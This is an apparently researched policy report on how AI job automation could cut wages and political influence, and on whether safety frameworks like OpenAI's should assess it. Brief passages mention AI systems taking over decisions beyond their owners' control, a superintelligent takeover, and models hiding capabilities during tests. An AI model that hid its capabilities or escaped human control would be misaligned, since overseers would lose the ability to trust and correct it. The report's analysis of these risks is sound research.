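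Acemoglu's forecast and Korinek and Suh's differ mostly because they assume different things about how much work AI will do and how soon, so they don't contradict each other. Acemoglu asked what AI would do in its first decade if it affected only a small share of tasks, while Korinek and Suh asked what would happen if it eventually took over all or nearly all of them.

In *‘We are driving in the fog’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that recent advances have since made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, although he still calls much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless." In July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, in signing "We Must Act Now," a statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could displace workers on a large scale. The statement makes no forecast, and Acemoglu did not give a new estimate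 of how much AI will raise productivity by signing it.

### Temporary and lasting losses

A catastrophe is harder to reverse if the demand for labor falls permanently. After a temporary shock, investment and new kinds of work eventually raise wages again, as in Korinek and Suh's fourth simulation. But in their model, wages don't recover after full automation, however much people invest.

Anthropic recommends temporary support for a temporary shock and more permanent support for a lasting one. It also warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock, such as tying income more closely to having a job, could make a lasting one worse.

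A temporary economic shock can permanently harm workers. Nine years of low wages would cover much of a person's career, and a bookkeeper who is 58 when the collapse begins may never benefit from the recovery. The displaced men in Pennsylvania were still earning less after 11 years and still dying at higher rates after 20 years.

It would also be hard to tell the two cases apart in time. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse in a similar way whether AI takes over all work within five years or takes over much of it and then stalls, so employment and wage data from the first few years would look much the same. The outcome depends on whether enough tasks remain that AI can't do, which a test could in principle help determine. But GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out much of the work most likely to remain, such as physical work, teamwork and dealing with clients, so even a near-perfect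 score on either test might not show which kind of shock was coming.

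## How losing economic value could cost people political influence

Some researchers argue that states and firms serve ordinary people partly because they depend on those people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI removes that dependence, people could lose influence over their society, even if the economy is rich and the government replaces all their lost wages.

### How work gives people influence

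*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between explicit and implicit ways people keep the economy and the state working in their interest. People exert explicit influence through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and they have implicit influence because the economy and the state can't function without them.

A bookkeeper at a plumbing firm has influence through both her vote and her economic value. She votes every few years, but her economic value gives others a constant reason to serve her interests, even if they don't care about her. The owner needs her every week to run the payroll, so he pays her decently and puts up with her taking most of August off. The government collects more income tax from her if she went to a good school and stays healthy. Shops stock what she and people like her want to buy.

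Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people's implicit influence, which comes from institutions needing them, matters more than their explicit influence, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. They cite historical research that traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to states' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labor about 60%, so people account for most of both demand and supply.

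The argument is that as AI does more work at lower cost, firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that replace them. Strikes become less effective because employers can operate without the strikers, and consumers have less money to influence what firms produce. The government gets more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it gains less from having educated and productive citizens. Companies that have grown rich from AI can also spend some of the money lobbying for laws that favor further automation.

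Governments could tax AI and give people the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 in tax. If she loses her job and receives a basic income of $20,000, she goes from paying the government $10,000 a year to costing it $20,000. The payments may still be a good idea, but she has to rely on a government that has less reason to listen to her.

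In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the worse one, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the incentives of powerful organizations. They think states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power through elections or revolt. AI that replaces most labor would remove the financial motive, and they doubt that the threat of elections or revolt would be enough.

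They expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff, then lay people off from the bottom of the hierarchy upward. The recent fall in hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI fits the start of this sequence, but it also fits several other explanations.

Drago and Laine also worry about people who start with nothing but ability. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. An investor with a billion dollars can't easily tell which of a thousand founders is brilliant, and the brilliant one may not want to work for him. AI talent would be easy to copy and buy, so a venture capital fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without finding any founders. Ambitious people without capital would then have nothing scarce to offer, and whoever owned capital at that point would have a lasting advantage.

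Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil accounts for about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share toward those levels in other countries as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun. Anyone can check this share every year, unlike most of their argument, but a change in tax rates could also move it.

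### Where the two accounts differ

Drago and Laine expect the people who own AI and other capital to hold power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might come to make so many decisions, so quickly, that even the owners lose control. Firms, governments and individuals would hand over the decisions for their own reasons, so this could happen without the systems plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also give culture as much weight as the economy and the state, since AI could take over much of the writing, advice and companionship that shape what people want.

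The two works also differ on whether wealth protects its owners, though in both, people who live on wages lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Drago and Laine would answer that AI would make such newcomers unnecessary.

Drago and Laine are more hopeful about remedies. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive, and control of AI to be spread widely. Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more the limits cost companies, the harder companies will try to get around them. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

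### Why both expect the loss to last

People can usually correct political mistakes because those who suffer from them can push back. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruelest regimes of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A state that ran on AI would not depend on people in this way. A country that tried to reverse automation alone could also fall behind competitors that kept automating.

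Drago and Laine add that AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries because it can't rely on oil forever, and has begun to reform its treatment of women at the same time. A government that relied on AI revenue would have much less reason to diversify.

These are good reasons to think lost influence would be hard to regain, but they don't show that regaining it would be impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. If a tax office leaves every decision to AI but parliament can still order it to hire people again, the loss isn't permanent. For the loss to be permanent, elections, courts and protest would all have to stop working.

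### What oil states show

Both works compare AI to oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. The resource curse is the claim that such wealth harms a country's politics or economy. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and finds strong evidence for one version of the claim, that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil has a negative effect on democracy.

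The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, so fewer people demand a say in government. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia tested part of this. Villagers in the taxation group monitored public officials more, while those in the windfall group did not. This supports the idea that people watch how governments spend their taxes, but the experiment didn't test whether governments ignore people who pay none.

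Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute that oil makes countries autocratic. In a 2011 study of data from 1800 to 2006, they found that changes in a country's oil income did not lead to changes in how democratic it was. Oil-rich countries might be autocratic for other reasons, or bad governments might pump more oil.

Ross replies that companies explore for less oil in badly governed countries, so any such bias should hide a resource curse rather than create the appearance of one. He also argues that a dictator may gain much more from decades of steady revenue than from one good year, which a study of short-term changes would miss. Andersen and Ross concede that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. Ross is defending his own earlier work, but other researchers confirmed the effect in the later period. They also found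 that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries, and oil states were as likely as others to become democratic. Governments then nationalized the industry, and after 1979 states without oil were almost three times as likely as oil states to become democratic. Private companies now earn most of the income from AI, so the earlier period may be the better comparison for AI. The later period would be the better comparison if governments came to depend on taxes from those companies.

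The evidence on existing democracies is much weaker. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms poorer ones with weak ones. Studies within countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, find that windfalls help elected local officials stay in office longer. Ross notes that this could mean either greater stability or less accountability.

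### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the best-known counterexample. It has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Drago and Laine attribute this to excellent government and note that Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service since 1905, long before it found oil. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

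In Cabrales and Hauk's theoretical model, from *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, natural resources reduce a population's education and skills where political institutions are bad and increase them where institutions are good. If AI income works the same way, established democracies are more likely to avoid harm than the phrase "resource curse" suggests.

Autocracies also vary in how well their citizens fare. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of about $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat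 of revolt. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, therefore goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty. But the same autocrat ruled Oman from 1971 to 2010, so Omanis gained little influence even though they gained hospitals.

A more basic limit of the comparison is that oil states still need people. About 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its hospitals, schools and oil platforms employ Norwegians. Drago and Laine conclude that the curse would be stronger with AI, which could replace people throughout the economy and the government. They may be right, but no oil state has ever been in that situation.

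### Unrest and the ballot box

In their 2000 article "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?", Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in 19th-century Europe gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Promising money wouldn't have worked, because elites could break the promise once the danger passed. For example, if workers can credibly threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, they should expect to receive a promised $1,000 a year only in that year, or $100 a year on average. The vote is a more credible promise because it lets people demand redistribution even in years when they can't credibly threaten revolt.

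If Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is right, people don't need jobs to have influence, as long as they can cause enough trouble. Some forms of trouble, most obviously strikes, do depend on jobs. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long, because a ruler can withdraw concessions later and AI would help governments spot opposition early. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the risk that a ruler will withdraw concessions is the reason to insist on the vote rather than accept a welfare program.

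Workers who lose out to machines have not withdrawn from politics so far. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. To measure exposure, the researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before automation, then combined how automatable those jobs were with how quickly the country was adopting robots. They did not rely on people's current jobs because they may already have lost a previous job to robots.

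This shows that automation can change how people vote while most of them still have work, but not that the voters got what they wanted or that their votes would have as much influence if their labor were no longer needed.

Bargaining power can also decline before anyone loses a job. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, makes this point about workers whose employers can compare their output with the price of an automated alternative. A bookkeeper who is afraid to ask for a raise because the owner has seen a demonstration of bookkeeping software has lost some influence but still counts as employed. The study distinguishes between compensating people for their losses and preserving some of their power, for example by giving workers more say or setting conditions on how firms use AI.

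### Why people might keep their influence

Voting rights do not depend on employment. Pensioners and students vote, and politicians often court pensioners. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, jury decisions and public opinion among people's checks on the state, and none requires a job. Pateman (1998), in *Contributing to Democracy*, criticizes the idea that citizens must earn their standing through employment. She was responding to a claim that was popular in the 1990s, which suggests the idea can attract support long before AI replaces most workers.

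History only partly supports this objection. In the 19th century, several US states that had dropped property requirements for voting still excluded paupers, who lived on public relief. Pensioners are also an imperfect test, because most have worked, many have children who work, and younger voters expect to grow old. In any case, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep the vote, but worry that it would matter less as elected politicians came to rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws.

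Owners of AI also need social peace. A data center is expensive, can't be moved and depends on a power line, so its owner has good reason to pay for a welfare state if the alternative is unrest. The Omani case suggests that such bargains can last for decades. But owners who pay only to avoid unrest have no reason to give people more influence than is needed to prevent it.

People would also keep legal claims on wealth. Many own homes, shares or pensions, and a public fund like Norway's could give everyone a stake in AI. In Korinek and Suh's growth model, the typical household gets richer even as wages collapse, because it owns the capital. At an assumed return of 3%, Norway's fund would pay each person about $9,000 a year, which is helpful but far less than a salary. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could grow richer in absolute terms while AI systems controlled an ever larger share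 of resources. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, focuses less on inequality than on the risk that society would have less incentive to care about people at all. Legal claims also need a state willing to enforce them, so people's hold on this wealth would still depend on politics.

The argument's weakest point is how much work AI would have to take over before people lost influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalls while people still do some essential tasks, those people could gain leverage. In the O-ring model of Gans and Goldfarb, automating part of a job can make the worker's remaining tasks more valuable, and an employer who depends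 on a few people for those tasks can hardly ignore them. Some workers' influence might therefore rise during partial automation and then fall sharply once AI could do their remaining tasks.

How likely people are to lose political influence in this way is a matter of judgment. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and also considers a world of great abundance and freedom possible. That view is easier to defend than a prediction that disempowerment will happen by default. Work, taxes and political voice are linked, but there is little evidence that breaking those links would undo an established democracy.

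Tests of AI capability would reveal little about this risk on their own. A high GDPval score could suggest that firms will soon need fewer people for certain office tasks, but it doesn't measure whether the people they no longer need can still win an election and get a law changed. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the labor share, the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how well elections and other democratic processes still influence outcomes.

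## How assessing job automation differs from assessing misuse

Developers have put more work into assessing biological misuse than almost any other danger. In 2025, researchers ran a large experiment on whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. Comparing that experiment with GDPval helps show which parts of a misuse assessment would carry over to job automation.

### A laboratory trial with novices

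In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

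Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They later calculated that, at the observed completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

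Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models of mid-2025 therefore plausibly gave modest help and probably did not give very large help, but they are well behind today's models.

### The differences one by one

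| | Biological misuse | Job automation |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | An attacker | Ordinary firms and their customers |
| Is the use allowed? | Developers forbid it | Developers sell it |
| Uses needed for severe harm | One may be enough | Millions together |
| What testers compare | Novices with the model and novices without it | The model's work and a professional's |
| Would refusing requests help? | Yes, if users can't get around the refusals | Only by withdrawing the product |
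| Can anyone trace the harm to one model? | Sometimes | Rarely |

Even a low success rate can be alarming in biology, because a single attack may be enough to cause serious harm. If 1,000 people attempt an attack and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to three. The same increase in a model's chance of producing usable financial accounts would make no difference to a plumbing firm, because displacement depends on how well and how cheaply a model does routine work for typical customers.

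How hard testers should push a model depends on whether they are assessing misuse or job automation. OpenAI runs its misuse tests at the model's highest settings, with a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what an attacker could get out of it. It treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. For job automation, the relevant user is a firm that wants the software to work without much trouble. If a model needs an engineer to supervise every run, its score is a poor guide to what a firm with thirty employees will do next month, although a supplier could later build the engineer's methods into a product.

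The laboratory trial measures uplift, so it has people in both groups, whereas GDPval tests the model working alone. A tool that makes a bookkeeper twice as fast but can't finish any task by itself would provide a lot of uplift and do badly on GDPval, yet it might displace more bookkeepers than a model that does a few tasks perfectly. The closest equivalent of the laboratory trial would give AI to a random half of a group of similar firms and compare the two halves' payrolls two years later. But firms with AI might take customers from firms without it, which would distort the comparison. The laboratory trial doesn't have this problem, because one novice's success doesn't make another novice fail.

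OpenAI lists three types of safeguard against malicious users, and none transfers easily to job automation. One is refusal, but refusing to do the books would defeat the purpose of bookkeeping software. Another is monitoring use and stopping offenders, but a reviewer who read every conversation between a plumbing firm and its bookkeeping software would find nothing wrong. The third is limiting access to trusted users, but a developer would trust an honest, well-run firm, which may also be the best at reorganizing its work to need fewer people.

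Tracing the harm is harder too. An attacker's conversations may remain in a developer's logs. A bookkeeper might lose her job because of accounting software that uses models from two developers, a bank that automated its statements, or an owner who wanted to cut costs anyway. (Attribution isn't easy in biology either. Participants in the trial could switch between three developers' models, so its result doesn't apply to any one of them.)

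### Harm without an offender

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea of structural risk because discussions of AI tended to divide dangers into misuse and accidents. They distinguish the categories by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user could prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer could prevent an accident, but a structural risk would stay about the same whichever individual acted differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

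AI can displace workers by making it more and more attractive to replace labor with capital. If the owner of a plumbing firm keeps his bookkeeper out of loyalty, he saves one job, but his competitors still have the same reason to automate. If their costs fall, he may not be able to afford to keep her for long.

The categories overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe show this with a fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018, which looked like a technical accident but had causes in the company and the market. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

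Biological misuse also has a structural side, because competition can push developers to release models before their safeguards are ready. Being structural is therefore not enough reason to exclude job automation from risk assessment, but it does mean that a response aimed at one user or developer probably won't achieve much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that structural risks often require collective action, and cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can sometimes act together.

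### Harm that builds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's ability to thrive. In a decisive risk, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gases are similar in that each emission is minor, but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

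Job loss is one part of Kasirzadeh's main scenario, set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, few new ones have appeared, and governments haven't managed to fund an adequate basic income. Manipulation, surveillance and insecure devices have also destroyed much of people's trust in each other and in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

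In this account, mass displacement can be worth assessing even if it isn't a catastrophe by itself. But it would also be harder to assess, because the danger depends on how job losses combine with other problems, which no test of a single model can measure. The accumulating threats in the scenario also include bioterrorism, so a danger can involve both misuse and accumulation.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict such a complicated process. She replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor it, and proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. That is reasonable, though she acknowledges that identifying the warning signs remains an open problem. The scenario illustrates how harms could combine, but it is not evidence of how likely that is or how much job loss a society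 can absorb.

### The effect of one release

A developer deciding whether to release a model might ask how much difference the release would make, which for job automation is often close to none.

Suppose six developers sell equally good models, which together displace a million office workers. If one developer withdraws its model, most of its customers switch to another. Prices rise a little, a few firms give up on automation, and 10,000 workers keep their jobs. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model accounts for only 10,000 of the lost jobs. But the six claims add up to 60,000 jobs, so the other 940,000 aren't attributed to any developer.

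Dividing a million lost jobs equally among six developers would assign about 167,000 to each. That might be a fair way to share the cost of helping the workers, but a developer that withheld its model would give up the revenue and save very few of those jobs. If a release threshold depended on the marginal effect, the difference that one release makes, the models could together displace a million workers without any one model reaching the threshold.

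Holding back a model has a larger marginal effect when its developer is ahead. If rivals will catch up in four months, holding it back could delay the displacement of a million workers by up to four months. With the full delay, workers paid $50,000 a year would together earn about $17 billion more, and governments would have longer to prepare. Rivals might also slow down if the leader did, but they could just as well speed up to take its customers.

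Misuse assessments face a version of the same problem. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The adjustment clause dates from April 2025 and may not survive the framework rewrite that Constantin described.

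One developer's safeguards against biological misuse can matter a great deal when other developers are also careful. If five of six capable models have effective safeguards, an attacker will look for the sixth, so protecting it removes the last easy option. Its developer can do this and still sell the model for nearly every other use. With job automation, all six developers deliberately sell the capability being assessed.

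Judging each release against the models already on the market can also hide growing risk. If every release raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, each looks harmless, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times as high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this kind of comparison could lead to exponential growth in risk. It adds that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't effectively take back one whose weights it has published.

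A fixed baseline avoids this drift. Later models don't raise OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological uplift, for example. GDPval's baseline, the professionals' own work, is fairly fixed too, so its scores reflect how much AI can do in total. They can help forecast what all similar models will do together, but they don't show how many jobs a developer would save by withholding its own model.

Job automation is also difficult to assess because its harms can appear slowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that may raise its danger threshold if public evidence emerges that models above it can spread without significant catastrophic risk. Such a rule could be badly misleading if applied to jobs, because firms may take years to reorganize around a model. A lack of layoffs in the first year after a rival's release would be weak evidence that the model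 is harmless.

### What the two tests have in common

Neither the biology trial nor GDPval directly measures the harm it is meant to warn about. Participants in the biology trial did separate exercises in a fully equipped laboratory. They didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project, so their success rates don't measure the chance of a successful attack. GDPval similarly leaves out much of what a real job involves.

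The trial also shows the risk of inferring real effects from benchmark scores. The models it used did very well on biology benchmarks, sometimes better than experts, but didn't measurably increase the number of novices who completed the core sequence. Forecasters in a companion survey had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to finish. Many participants had trouble getting accurate help from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. A small firm that has never employed a bookkeeper could have the same problem with AI-written accounts.

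Misuse and job displacement both depend on steps outside the model. An attack requires someone with the intention, materials and practical skill to carry it out, and the police or a supplier may stop them. Displacement depends on demand and on whether employers adopt the model and reorganize work around it. In both cases, a high score on a capability test is at most evidence that one obstacle has become smaller. Developers accept this limitation in biology and still take precautions, so it isn't by itself a reason to ignore job automation.

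Job automation is easier to assess than misuse in one respect. Employers hire and lay people off every month, so researchers can check a work test's predictions against what happens and correct the test if those predictions are wrong. Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to check how well test scores predict them.

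## How frameworks and laws select dangers, and where job automation falls

OpenAI tracks a capability in its Preparedness Framework if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It based these five criteria partly on a framework by Meta.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that nine of twelve developers monitor two to four dangers, and that most don't explain why they include some and leave out others. Cohere is an exception, excluding nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers research on their likelihood too immature. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria but don't explain why the excluded categories fail them, so judging whether job automation meets OpenAI's criteria requires interpreting their wording. None of the twelve has a clear process for discovering kinds of danger it hasn't already considered.

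| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does job automation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | Not yet |
| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Depends on what counts as damage |
| Net new | The outcome could not happen with 2021 tools at the same scale or cost | Only if displacement is very broad or fast |
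| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can repair it | Usually not |

### Plausible and measurable

The first criterion is easy to meet because it requires only a possible causal path, with no minimum probability. Job automation has several such paths, including a wage collapse, a recession and a loss of political influence. Doubts about individual steps make these outcomes less likely but don't rule them out.

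The second requirement is harder to meet. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give such different scores for the same model that they can't both closely track the same harm. In the IMF data, vacancies in exposed occupations stopped declining relative to those in other occupations while AI kept improving.

OpenAI is less strict in practice, however. It runs automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If the results call for more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. The biology tests cover skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and these too are only indirect evidence that a model could help with an attack. Job automation could be assessed in the same two stages, with GDPval as the automated test and a trial in real firms as the deep dive, but there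 is no agreed score at which large-scale displacement becomes likely.

A work test could still be useful for ruling out danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws on frontier AI, notes that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but can't establish that it is above one. GPT-4o did badly enough on GDPval that trying it first would have slowed professionals down, so it was unlikely to replace many of them. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, which is a reason to investigate further.

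### Whether lost wages count as damage

OpenAI doesn't define "economic damage" or say over what period to count it. If every dollar of lost wages counts, a fairly small percentage fall in wages would be enough. The table assumes a round $13 trillion for total annual US wages and uses the $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn.

| Wages lost in a year | Share of all US wages | Share of wages in GDPval's occupations |
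|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| $300 billion | 2.3% | 10% |
| $500 billion | 3.8% | 16.7% |

Smaller losses could also add up. A lasting fall of 0.5% would cost workers $65 billion a year, or $325 billion over five years.

But much of what workers lose goes to other people. Suppose software that costs $5,000 a year per job replaces six million workers who each earn $50,000 a year, and none of them finds other work for a year. The workers lose $300 billion. Their employers, or the employers' customers, save $270 billion, and the other $30 billion pays for the software. The same work still gets done, so even if all $30 billion goes on chips, electricity and other real costs, the country as a whole is only $30 billion worse off. If the workers instead found jobs that paid just $10,000, they would produce another $60 billion and the country would be better off overall.

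By this net count, six million people out of work for a year would fall far short of OpenAI's definition, at least before including any effects on spending or health.

People don't usually count other kinds of damage this way. When criminals extort $100 million from a hospital, the hospital's loss is the criminals' gain, but people still count the whole sum as damage because the criminals had no right to it. A plumbing firm, however, has the right to buy cheaper bookkeeping. If its bookkeeper's lost salary counts as damage, so does the income a shop loses when a supermarket opens nearby.

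A compromise is to give more weight to poorer people's losses. Economists sometimes assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so that a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone earning $50,000 a year as to someone earning $500,000. If the whole $270 billion in savings went to people with incomes of $500,000, it would offset only about $27 billion of the workers' losses. If it went to customers with the same incomes as the workers, it would count in full. Under this approach, the severity of the harm depends heavily on who owns the firms and how far prices fall.

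Deaths are easier to count than dollar losses, because nobody gains the years that someone else loses. Deaths like those in Sullivan and von Wachter's Pennsylvania study therefore make a stronger case than dollar losses that mass displacement is severe.

### What would be new about it

Many people losing their jobs is not, by itself, a net new outcome. Recessions and Chinese imports put many people out of work long before frontier AI existed, and accounting software was already entering invoices in 2021.

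But OpenAI's wording also covers the scale and cost of an outcome. No software in 2021 could have done a large share of the tasks in law, accounting, finance and programming for a few dollars each. Rapid displacement across most office occupations would meet the criterion, but the decline of bookkeeping alone would not.

### How fast, and how hard to repair

The fifth criterion is the hardest for job automation to meet. Its first half is ambiguous, because OpenAI asks whether people feel the harm immediately "once realized", which seems to measure time from the outcome rather than from the model's release. An attacker might spend months preparing a biological attack that then harms people within days. Similarly, displacement could build up for years before setting off a banking crisis that people felt within weeks.

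This half makes more sense if it means that the harm arrives too fast for anyone to respond. Read literally, it would cover almost anything, since a bookkeeper feels the loss of her salary in the first month. Most displacement would be slow enough to allow a response. Even in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within five years, wages take about three years to collapse.

The other half depends on what "feasible" means. Governments can extend unemployment benefits, pay for training and tax capital more heavily, so lost income looks repairable. But the United States was also rich enough to compensate the regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, and some of them were still struggling two decades later. Job automation usually fails this criterion if a remedy is feasible whenever a country has the money and administration to carry it out, but the answer is much less clear if the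 remedy also has to be politically likely. OpenAI doesn't require certainty, since it described AI self-improvement as only "potentially irremediable" when it made it a separate category.

The answers to the last three criteria also depend on which outcome people have in mind.

| Outcome | Severe? | Net new? | Instantaneous or irremediable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few occupations shrink | Usually not | No | No |
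| AI causes a deep recession | Yes | Doubtful, since recessions also happen without AI | Partly: people feel it quickly, but governments can respond |
| Wages collapse across the economy | Yes, if workers' losses count in full | Yes | Only if governments can't or won't redistribute |
| People permanently lose political influence | Unclear, since the definition covers only deaths, injuries and dollars | Yes | Yes |

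A permanent loss of political influence fits the fifth criterion best, but it is also the outcome a work test would predict least well.

OpenAI has a second list, called "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to hide what it can do during tests. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these capabilities, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. Job automation isn't on this list either, although it seems to fit the description. Adding it would commit OpenAI to research without requiring it to hold back a model because it can do work such as bookkeeping.

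### The precedent of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, a danger that resembles job automation in some ways. The Critical level for persuasion described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and did not make it a Research Category.

The company's reasons were that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The second reason applies equally to job automation, which a developer can't fix alone. It supports involving governments,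 but it doesn't justify ending measurement, because governments would need the results too.

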